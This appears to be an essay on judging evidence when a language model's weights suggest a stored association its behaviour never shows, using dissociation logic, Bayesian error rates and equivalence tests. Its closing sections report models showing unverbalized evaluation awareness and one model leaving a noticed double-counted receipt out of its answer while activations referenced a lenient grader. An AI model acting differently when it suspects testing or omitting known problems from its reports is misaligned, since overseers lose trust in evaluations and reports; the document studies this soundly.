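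Random noise is also too easy a comparison, because Altaf found that the difference between two unrelated trained models beats it too. Comparing two identical models does not help much either. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) sensibly uses that test for a method that learns features from activations and might invent some. With a weight score, however, two identical models give ΔW = 0, so every pair scores zero however bad the scoring method is. Shams with shuffled pairings are a much harder comparison.

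### Checks in order of cost

The cheapest checks can save the investigator from running the expensive ones.

1. Check the files. Altaf found that one public fine-tuned model, OLMo 2 1B, had a cosine similarity of 0.00 with the main release of its supposed base model, compared with 0.995 for a different saved version. The difference between the unrelated pair still looked much like a real update on a standard measure of concentration. The investigator should also count the weights that did not change, because in Altaf's first training runs, rounding had left 77–98% of them untouched.
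2. Run the weight test on unrelated adapters and on other rare surnames. This needs only matrix arithmetic.
3. Compare log-probabilities in the base and fine-tuned models, which takes a few forward passes for each pair of names.
4. Run the rest of the battery, starting with copied passages. This takes hundreds or thousands of answers, and even the right context may need several attempts. When Goel and colleagues put the secret code in front of a single question, the altered models revealed their hidden topics only some of the time.
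5. Repeat the log-probability comparison and the copied passages on earlier saved versions of the model, if any exist.
6. Train the shams and run both tests on them. Any success in the earlier steps remains provisional until this is done.
7. Intervene on the activations, using layers chosen on other chemists, in both the real model and the shams.
8. Retrain copies on other chemists and see whether Sennholt returns.
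9. Plant enough associations to measure how often each test succeeds and fails. A model can hold many planted links at once, but the training has to resemble the original.

Only steps 5, 7 and 8 can distinguish suppression from a link that the model never used. Without saved versions of the model, it may be impossible to tell them apart. Suppression is more plausible if the fine-tuned model gives Sennholt a lower probability than the base model did. A successful intervention doesn't show which of the two occurred, since Zhong and Raghunathan found that interventions can also work on capabilities that unlearning was meant to remove.

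### One-way and two-way dissociations

Neuropsychologists face a similar problem when a brain injury impairs one ability and spares another. As Davies explains in *Double Dissociation* (2010), Hans-Lukas Teuber set out the standard reasoning for such cases in 1955. Injuries to the temporal lobes can impair a patient's ability to tell things apart by sight but not by touch. This *single dissociation* might mean only that sight is more vulnerable to such injuries. Teuber therefore wanted a second patient, with an injury elsewhere, who showed the reverse pattern, and he called the two cases together a *double dissociation*.

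Two patients with memory problems show why the reverse case matters. After surgery, HM could repeat six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. This fitted the leading theory of the 1960s, in which everything reached long-term memory through short-term memory, because forming long-term memories could require more than a working short-term memory. KF did not fit the theory, because he could recall only the first of two digits yet learned new material normally. His case shifted support towards theories with a separate route into long-term memory.

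The Brandvik mismatch resembles HM's case. To give an answer, a model may need everything the weight test detects, plus a working route to the output. Or the weight test may be more sensitive, detecting weak links while the battery detects only strong ones. To argue that the two tests measure different things, the investigator also needs a counterpart to KF, a model that gives the answer even though the weight test doesn't detect the association.

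An example from Tim Shallice shows that the comparison has to be between models. Suppose two models have each learned many links, and each test finds the following share of them.

| | Weight test | Battery |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 20% |
| Model B | 70% | 95% |

B scores higher than A on both tests, so stronger links in B could explain all the results. They resemble a double dissociation because A scores higher on the weight test than on the battery, while B scores higher on the battery than on the weight test. Shallice called such a pattern a *resource artefact*. If B scored 30% on the weight test instead, A would score higher on that test and B would score higher on the battery. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* proves that no single quantity can produce this crossover if both scores can only stay level or rise as the quantity increases. Links would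 have to be stronger in B than in A to explain B's higher battery score, but weaker to explain its lower weight score.

That condition may not hold for language models. Training that repeats one sentence many times might make a link easier to read from the weights but harder for the model to use. A single quantity, the amount of repetition, would then raise one score and lower the other. Kadlec and van Rooij discuss a stronger pattern, Dunn and Kirsner's *reversed association*, in which the scores rise together across some conditions and move in opposite directions across others. A single quantity cannot produce this pattern if each score only rises or only falls as the quantity grows.

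### Evidence for the opposite pattern

Swadha and colleagues trained some adapters to recite a skill document and others only to answer as though the document were in the prompt. With no document in the prompt, the second kind restored 47–58% of the improvement that the original document gave on tasks that needed the skill. But the researchers' best writers recovered only 1–2% of the documents' instructions from these adapters, compared with 80–93% from the adapters trained to recite.

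However, the writers ran the adapter instead of only reading its weights, and they had been trained only on adapters that store the text. A writer trained on the other kind recovered about 7%, so some of the failure came from how the writers were trained. The study therefore shows that a particular method can fail to read behaviour that works. It does not show a crossover for single facts, which would require running both tests on the same planted associations.

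### Objections to the logic

Teuber held that "conclusive proof" required a double dissociation, but Lawrence Weiskrantz wrote in 1968 that a double dissociation was logically insufficient, though still valuable. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* tests the logic by systematically damaging a simple electrical system whose parts are known, and argues that double dissociations typically would not reveal those parts.

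Juola and Plunkett produced apparent double dissociations in a neural network with a single mechanism (*Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, reissued in 2022). They explain these as the two extremes of an ordinary bell curve. An investigator who trains 200 models and picks the two most extreme could find a crossover in the same way. She should measure that pair again, preferably after retraining with new seeds.

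Davies accepts that other explanations are always possible, but he replies that scientists infer the best explanation, so a double dissociation only has to shift support between theories. Glymour (1994), in *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, argues that what an investigator can conclude from a pattern of deficits depends on what they already assume about the system.

Two of those assumptions apply differently to language models. Neuropsychologists assume that patients had the same mental architecture before their injuries, which is easier to guarantee for models fine-tuned from one base. They also assume that an injury only removes components. Fine-tuning can add routes as well as damage old ones, so a double dissociation between fine-tuned models may reflect a division that fine-tuning created rather than one that was already there.

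Research on unconscious perception faces a related problem, since a stimulus may affect people's responses even though they report not seeing it. Schmidt, Wolkersdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts*, compare a measure of awareness to a barometer. A barometer that sometimes sticks can still be useful, but a needle that hasn't moved is poor evidence that the pressure hasn't changed. Similarly, a set of behavioural tests that finds nothing shows that the association has no effect on behaviour only if the tests would detect any effect, however small.

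They also criticise selecting only the trials on which people reported seeing nothing, because some of those reports arise by chance. Mismatches between a model's weights and behaviour could arise the same way. Suppose a model can express all of its 1,000 learned links, but the battery randomly misses 10% of them. If the weight test finds 80 of those 100 links, the investigator will have 80 mismatches and no hidden links. A second run of the battery with fresh samples would recover about 90 of the 100.

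Schmidt and colleagues recommend varying a condition and plotting the two measures against each other. For associations, the investigator could vary the amount of later training and see whether the battery score falls while the weight score rises. She would not need a model whose behaviour no longer showed the association at all.

### A worked calculation

An investigator who knows how often each test is right can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of a stored link. In this invented example, the weight test finds 80% of stored links in planted models and the battery finds 90%. In shams, the weight test gives a false alarm 5% of the time and the battery 1%.

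Suppose she first thinks the model is as likely as not to have stored the link, a prior of 0.5. She needs the probability of a positive weight test and a negative battery in each case:

stored: 0.5 × 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.040

not stored: 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.02475

The probability that the model stored the link is then

0.040 / (0.040 + 0.02475) ≈ 0.62.

With a prior of 0.1, the two products are 0.008 and 0.04455, and the probability is 15%. The same result in whole numbers, for 10,000 possible links, looks like this:

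| | Prior 0.5 | Prior 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stored links | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Stored, with a mismatch | 400 | 80 |
| Not stored, with a mismatch | about 248 | about 446 |
| Share of mismatches with a stored link | 62% | 15% |

The mismatch multiplies the prior odds of a stored link by only 1.6, because the two results nearly cancel. A positive weight test is 16 times as likely with a stored link as without one (0.80/0.05), and a negative result on the behavioural battery is about a tenth as likely (0.10/0.99).

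A mismatch is less likely to indicate a hidden link when the behavioural test battery is better at finding stored links. If the battery found 99% of them, the probability of a hidden link would fall from 62% to 14%, because the battery would rarely miss a stored link. A more specific weight test raises the probability. Cutting that test's false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it from 62% to 89%.

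The share of links the battery finds also depends on which planted models the investigator keeps. If she discards every model that fails to name its town, the battery will find almost every link in the models that remain, and the calculation will rule out hidden links before she has tested for them.

### When the tests fail on the same links

Multiplying 0.80 by 0.10 assumes that, among stored links, the weight test works equally well whether or not the battery succeeds. The calculation makes the same assumption about false alarms. This assumption is called *conditional independence*, and *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* calls it a strong assumption in medicine.

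It fails if the links that are hardest to recall are also hardest to read, perhaps because the model learned them weakly. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the medical equivalent, in which a second test is less sensitive among the people whom the first test missed. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* handles this by subtracting a covariance c from the product. For stored links, the chance of a mismatch becomes

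0.80 × 0.10 − c.

With positive dependence, c can range from 0 to 0.08. At the halfway point, which that study uses for moderate dependence, the weight test finds only 40% of the links that the battery misses. The probability of a stored link then falls from 62% to 45% with a prior of 0.5, and from 15% to 8% with a prior of 0.1. At the upper limit, the weight test misses every link that the battery misses, so every mismatch is a false alarm.

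Dependence in the other direction helps much less. Even if the weight test detected every link that the battery missed, the 62% would rise only to 67%. These figures are based on independent false alarms, but dependence between them would make a smaller difference.

The investigator can avoid the assumption by counting mismatches directly in her planted models and shams, but this takes many planted links. If she plants 100 and the battery misses ten, the weight test might find four of those ten, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 74%. Planting 1,000 would give her about 100 misses to count.

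### When planted links are easier than real ones

Error rates from planted models apply to real ones only if the links are equally hard to find in both. The differences in readability between matched models are one reason to doubt this, and Szablewski and colleagues give another. When they put the material for a quirk into a model's original preference training instead of adding it afterwards, the models were often harder to read. *How to train your model organism* asks that a planted model's text and activations carry no obvious unrealistic signals on general prompts, and finds that Szablewski and colleagues' study did not report such a check.

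The effect on the calculation depends on which test gets worse.

| Share of real links found | Stored, prior 0.5 | Stored, prior 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight test 80%, battery 90% (as planted) | 62% | 15% |
| Weight test 20%, battery 90% | 29% | 4% |
| Weight test 80%, battery 50% | 89% | 47% |
| Weight test 20%, battery 50% | 67% | 18% |

A mismatch can become evidence against a stored link if real links are harder to read, and it becomes much better evidence for one if they are harder to recall. The last row is close to the original answer only because the two errors happen to offset each other.

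### Known and unknown training

An investigator who trained the model herself knows that the texts linked Brandvik to Sennholt, so she only has to determine whether the model learned the link. She can base her prior on other links from the same texts. If the model gives the right town for 75 of 100 other chemists, a prior of 75% is reasonable, and the mismatch raises it to 83%. She can also repeat the training. If most new copies give Sennholt, the texts are sufficient for a model to learn the link, and something went wrong in this run.

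An auditor who doesn't know what the model was trained on has a much lower prior for any given pair. If a firm trained 100 links and the auditor searches a million possible pairs of people and towns, the same error rates will produce about 49,500 mismatches, of which only eight will be stored links. For a mismatch to be as likely real as false, the weight test would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 124,000. By the rule of three, confirming that rate would take about 370,000 independent sham pairs with no false alarms.

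Tests on the audited model cannot provide the missing error rates either. Two yes-or-no tests sort the pairs into four groups, whose shares add up to one, so the results give only three independent numbers. The calculation has seven unknowns: the prior, two error rates for each test, and the covariance between the tests for stored links and for absent links. At least four of these have to come from elsewhere. Assuming that the tests err independently removes the two covariances, but *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found in simulations that wrongly assuming this biases the estimates of the tests' accuracy.

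Even if a pair were positive on both tests, the auditor could not conclude that the firm had trained that link. Of the million pairs, about 572 would be positive on both tests, and only 72 of those would be links the firm had trained.

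## Reporting the mismatch

Readers need the error rates, the controls and the number of pairs searched to work out how likely it is that the weights store a link. A sentence such as "the weights link Brandvik to Sennholt, but the model never names the town" leaves all of these out.

| What to report | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The association and its direction | A link from Brandvik to Sennholt can exist without one from Sennholt to Brandvik |
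| The training data, or a statement that it is unknown | If the texts stated the link, the only question is whether the model learned it; if nobody knows the texts, the pair may have come from a search of a million |
| The grade of claim: trace, readable, usable or recalled | Each grade needs different evidence |
| Every internal test, with its result on the base model and the shams | A high score means little if the shams score just as high |
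| Every probe in the battery, with its sampling settings, number of samples and upper bound | "No probe recovered it" covers only the probes on the list |
| What the investigator fixed before seeing any results | Some town always comes first, so a town chosen afterwards proves nothing |
| What she tried and dropped | Ten scores give ten chances of a lucky result |
| Which probes she could not run | Without token probabilities, for example, she could easily miss a small shift |

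A short report on the invented case could read as follows.

> Four hundred known training texts placed Ottilie Brandvik in Sennholt, always naming her first. The fine-tuned model's weights hold a readable association from Brandvik to Sennholt that none of the behavioural tests recovered. A weight score chosen in advance ranked Sennholt first among 50 matched towns, but never first in 99 shams with shuffled pairings. The model never linked the two names in 200 answers to each of five kinds of prompt (copied passages, direct questions, reversed questions, paraphrases and biographies), so the average rate for each kind is below 2.3% (joint 95% bounds). The same prompts recovered the towns of 75 of 100 other chemists. Across 100 questions, fine-tuning changed Sennholt's probability relative to controls by a factor of 0.86 to 1.42 (90% interval), within the preset limits of 0.5 and 2. A second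 weight score ranked Sennholt ninth, and the claim does not rely on it. No earlier saved versions of the model exist, and nobody has tried interventions or retraining, so suppression, disuse and a false reading all remain possible.

The prompts and sampling settings belong in an appendix. The second weight score matters even though the claim doesn't use it. If the investigator named the first score in advance, this model would score ahead of all 99 shams by chance one time in 100, but if she picked the better of two scores after seeing both, that could happen nearly one time in 50.

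### When a null result is informative

The limits of 0.5 and 2 in the model report come from a method for testing whether an effect is too small to matter. An ordinary significance test can't do this. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but included only 100. They concluded the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

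Small studies can also miss an effect that is clear in their combined results. Altman and Bland cite 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks. Only five found a significant benefit, but all 24 together showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Several kinds of probe could likewise each show a small, non-significant shift towards Sennholt that becomes clear when the results are combined. The report should therefore give the size of each shift as well as whether it was significant.

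Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains how to argue that an effect is negligible. The investigator first states the smallest effect of interest, Δ. She then runs two one-sided tests, one against the possibility that the true effect is Δ or more, and the other against the possibility that it is −Δ or less. If m is the average effect over n questions and s is its standard deviation, the two test statistics are

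t₁ = (m − Δ) / (s/√n) and t₂ = (m + Δ) / (s/√n).

She can call the effect negligible if t₁ is far enough below zero and t₂ is far enough above it. With each test at the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies between −Δ and Δ.

In the Brandvik example, the effect is the change in Sennholt's log-probability after subtracting the changes for other chemists and towns. Suppose the investigator sets Δ at 0.69 and the standard deviation across questions is 1.5. A change of 0.69 corresponds to doubling or halving the probability.

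| Questions | Average shift | 90% interval | Probability multiplied by | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | −0.77 to 0.97 | 0.46 to 2.64 | Undetermined |
| 100 | 0.10 | −0.15 to 0.35 | 0.86 to 1.42 | The average effect is smaller than a doubling or halving |
| 400 | 0.30 | 0.18 to 0.42 | 1.19 to 1.53 | There is an effect, but it is smaller than a doubling |

An ordinary test would find no significant difference in the first two rows, but only the second row is evidence that the effect is small. In the third row, the association does change the model's behaviour, but by less than the smallest change the investigator had decided would matter.

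She needs both limits because training can also make an answer less likely. If only a rise matters, Lakens allows a single test against the upper limit. By his approximation, about 40 questions would give an 80% chance of showing equivalence here if the true shift is zero. Halving Δ would require four times as many questions.

The result depends on Δ, so the auditor has to justify the chosen value in the report. When neither theory nor practice suggests a value, Lakens proposes using the smallest effect that the researchers have enough data to detect. This is a poor rule for an audit because it gives an auditor with a small budget a more lenient limit. Practical consequences are a better guide. For example, if the base model names the town of Sennholt in about three answers in 10,000, doubling that rate gives about six in 10,000, which might be rare enough to ignore.

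Like the upper bounds on sampled answers, the result covers only the average over her list of questions.

Sampled answers are harder to interpret without log-probabilities. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, recommends likelihood ratios, which compare how well two stated hypotheses predict the data. Getting 200 answers without Sennholt is about seven times as likely at a probability of 0.0003, the base model's value, as at 0.01. That is just short of the ratio of 8 that Halsey cites as moderately strong evidence. But the result is only about 1.6 times as likely at 0.0003 as at 0.0025, the fine-tuned model's probability in the earlier example. The 200 answers are therefore fairly good evidence against a large effect but almost no evidence against a small one.

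### Four overstatements

"A weight test linked Brandvik to Sennholt, but none of 1,000 sampled answers did" is a better report of the mismatch than "The model secretly knows where Brandvik worked." "Secretly" implies that the model is withholding the answer, but later training may have displaced it, or the weight reading may be false. Some models do hide things, such as those that Sheshadri and colleagues trained not to admit their behaviours, but a mismatch alone doesn't show that this is one of them. The meaning of "knows" is also in dispute.

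Reporting that "the association has no behavioural effect" treats a failure to find an effect as proof that there is none. *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence* (Altman and Bland, 2004) criticises a similar claim that removing children's adenoids is not effective against ear infections, when the confidence interval was compatible with an 18% absolute reduction in risk. The investigator could write, "Averaged over 100 questions, the association changed Sennholt's probability by less than a factor of two in either direction." She should add that other questions might give a different result.

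The weights prove that training changed the model, but not that it stored a link to Sennholt. That link is inferred from a score that somebody chose and that can be wrong. In the earlier probability calculation, the mismatch multiplied the odds of a stored link by only 1.6. If the investigator wrote the training texts, those texts may be better evidence than the weights that the model had a link to learn. She could write, "Sennholt ranked higher in this model than in any of 99 shams, which would happen by chance one time in 100."

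When neither test finds a link, the auditor could report that result with the miss rate she measured: "Neither test linked Brandvik to Sennholt. Together they missed 4% of similar links in planted models." The miss rate depends on whether the tests tend to miss the same links. With the detection rates from the earlier calculation (80% for the weight test and 90% for the battery), both tests miss 2% of stored links if their errors are independent, but could miss as many as 10% if they aren't. Writing "The model is clean" would claim too much, because she tested only one pair and the model may have learned thousands of others.

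### The dispute over "knows"

*Defining Knowledge* (2024) surveyed philosophers and computer scientists and found that they prefer different definitions of knowledge. For language models, the main disagreement is whether to define it by behaviour, internal scores or causal use.

The simplest behavioural definition requires one correct answer. In *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024), a model has mastered a fact if it correctly fills the gap in a sentence that states the fact. But *Defining Knowledge* notes that a model may complete one sentence correctly and fail on another with the same meaning, and asks whether the model should have to get every paraphrase right. It also asks whether a model can know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it doesn't know that he lives in Miami. Calderon and colleagues require a model to succeed on four ordinary questions, while Gong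 and colleagues accept success in a single suitable context.

The best argument for a behavioural definition is that anyone who can question the model can check the claim. Users also learn what to expect when they ask about Brandvik, without having to trust a classifier that might have learned the answer during its own training. The definition's weakness is that the verdict can depend on the choice of questions.

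Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge by whether a score ranks correct answers above wrong ones, and they apply this definition to both outputs and internal activations. They argue for examining activations because producing a correct answer takes more than telling it from a wrong one. The model may output a more probable answer instead, or it may recognise a fact as true when asked but almost never generate it. If the activations reliably separate true answers from false ones, it seems odd to call the model ignorant because of its outputs. One objection is that the model may never use the information that a classifier finds.

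A causal definition requires the information to affect what the model does. The argument for this is that we expect knowledge to guide behaviour. Anthropic reasons similarly about emotions in its April 2026 *system card* (a safety report published with a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview. It treats readings of emotion-related activations as more than a measure of the text's tone, because steering the model with the vectors used for those readings changes its behaviour.

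The causal definition doesn't specify which interventions count. Researchers can remove a representation to test whether the model is using it, or copy it to another layer to test whether the model could use it. Removing a link between Brandvik and Sennholt might not change the model's behaviour, even if copying the link to another layer does.

The same results lead to different descriptions.

| Result | Behaviour across contexts | Internal scoring | Causal use |
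|---|---|---|---|
| Only a weight score links the names | Does not know, as far as anyone has tested | Not yet tested | Not yet tested |
| A linear probe ranks Sennholt above 49 matched towns, but every question fails | Does not know, as far as anyone has tested | Knows | Not yet tested |
| Copying an activation between preset layers makes the model answer "Sennholt" | The unaltered model does not know, as far as anyone has tested | Not yet tested | Knows, if being able to use the link is enough |
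| Only a copied obituary brings out "Sennholt" | Depends on how many contexts must succeed | Not yet tested | Knows, at least in that context |

The model report describes the first row, which is not yet enough for any side of this dispute to say that the model knows where Brandvik worked. A report can avoid most of the problem by grading its claims as "readable", "usable" or "recalled", which roughly correspond to internal scoring, causal use and behaviour. Readers can then apply whichever definition of knowledge they prefer.

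### How Anthropic worded a mismatch

The Mythos Preview card also reports a case where internal and behavioural evidence differed. The case concerns *evaluation awareness*, meaning signs that the model is treating a situation as a test, rather than a link between two names. Anthropic looked for these signs in conversations with an automated auditor, after removing those whose setup mentioned testing. A tool called an *activation verbalizer* turned the model's activations just before each reply into short, plain-language descriptions. Anthropic then graded whether the descriptions, and separately the model's visible text, mentioned an evaluation.

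Awareness is *verbalized* if the model's reply or written reasoning mentions an evaluation, *latent* if internal methods suggest it, and *unverbalized* if it is latent but not verbalized. The summary at the start of the card's alignment assessment is less precise than these definitions. It reports evidence that the model "privately considers the possibility that it's being tested" in about 29% of transcripts.

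In the detailed results, this figure depends on what is counted. Some form of awareness appeared in 7.6% of the model's turns. When Anthropic counted separate conversations as the model saw them, 71.3% showed no unverbalized awareness. The remaining 28.7% is presumably the source of the 29%. A full investigation can contain many such conversations, and a majority of full investigations contained some latent awareness. Anthropic suggests that this may partly reflect later "debrief" conversations that discuss evaluation openly. A reader who takes "transcript" to mean a full investigation would therefore get the wrong number.

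*Evaluation Awareness*, a commentary on the card, breaks down the 7.6%. Awareness appeared only internally in 6.5% of turns, only in the text in 0.8%, and in both in 0.3%. So when the model's text did mention a test, the internal method detected awareness only about a quarter of the time. This may be partly because the method used activations from before the reply, and the idea of a test could arise later. Misses could make the internal figure too low, just as false alarms could make it too high, and the phrase "privately considers" doesn't convey this uncertainty.

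Anthropic reports controls and unfavourable results. In 465 transcripts of ordinary coding work inside the company, it found latent awareness in seven of about 2,700 turns and verbalized awareness in none. It warns that false alarms could be more common in real conversations with higher stakes, which would more closely resemble the tests. A second internal measure was noisy and agreed only weakly with the first.

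The card also reports no obvious differences in alignment scores between the scenarios that produced the most unverbalized awareness and the others. It gives no interval or smallest effect of interest, so readers can't tell whether the difference was small or the comparison was too weak to detect a larger one.

To test for a causal effect, Anthropic suppressed three related directions in the activations of an earlier version of the model, using unrelated directions as a control. Misaligned behaviour increased and verbalized awareness fell, but the effects on deception and power-seeking were limited. The card calls the increase in misaligned behaviour "modest" in one place and "moderate" in another. These results support a claim that such representations affected some behaviours in that version, but they don't establish that every internal reading in the final model was a private thought.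 A more careful summary would be "Internal readings suggested unverbalized evaluation awareness in about 29% of separate conversations."

Three months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 often used more careful wording, such as saying that the model "internally represents" a task as graded. In one example, the model was auditing expenses and noticed that it would count a receipt twice. In its visible reasoning, the model said it would note the overlap, but it left the note out of its final answer. A method similar to the activation verbalizer produced phrases about a lenient grader, although nothing in the prompt mentioned one. The card also warns that the activations came from an earlier version of the model.

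Other phrases in the card are stronger, such as that the model is "internally aware" that an action is destructive. Most of the evidence came from transcripts that monitoring had already flagged as concerning, and the card gives no rates for these findings. A Claude-based investigator searched for the mismatches, Claude grouped them, and people then reviewed the results. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier card, warns that evaluators from the same model family may agree because they share assumptions.

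The Opus 5 card also reproduces a statement by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested the model before release. When the institute did not ask about testing, the model mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.8% of evaluations. But when the institute asked it directly to tell real deployment data from synthetic copies, the model was right 95% of the time. The institute writes that it is unclear whether models can act on such awareness without mentioning it, although there is some evidence that they can. It therefore cannot be confident that good behaviour in its tests represents behaviour in deployment. It also says it tested a limited range of research sabotage scenarios and no other kinds of risk.
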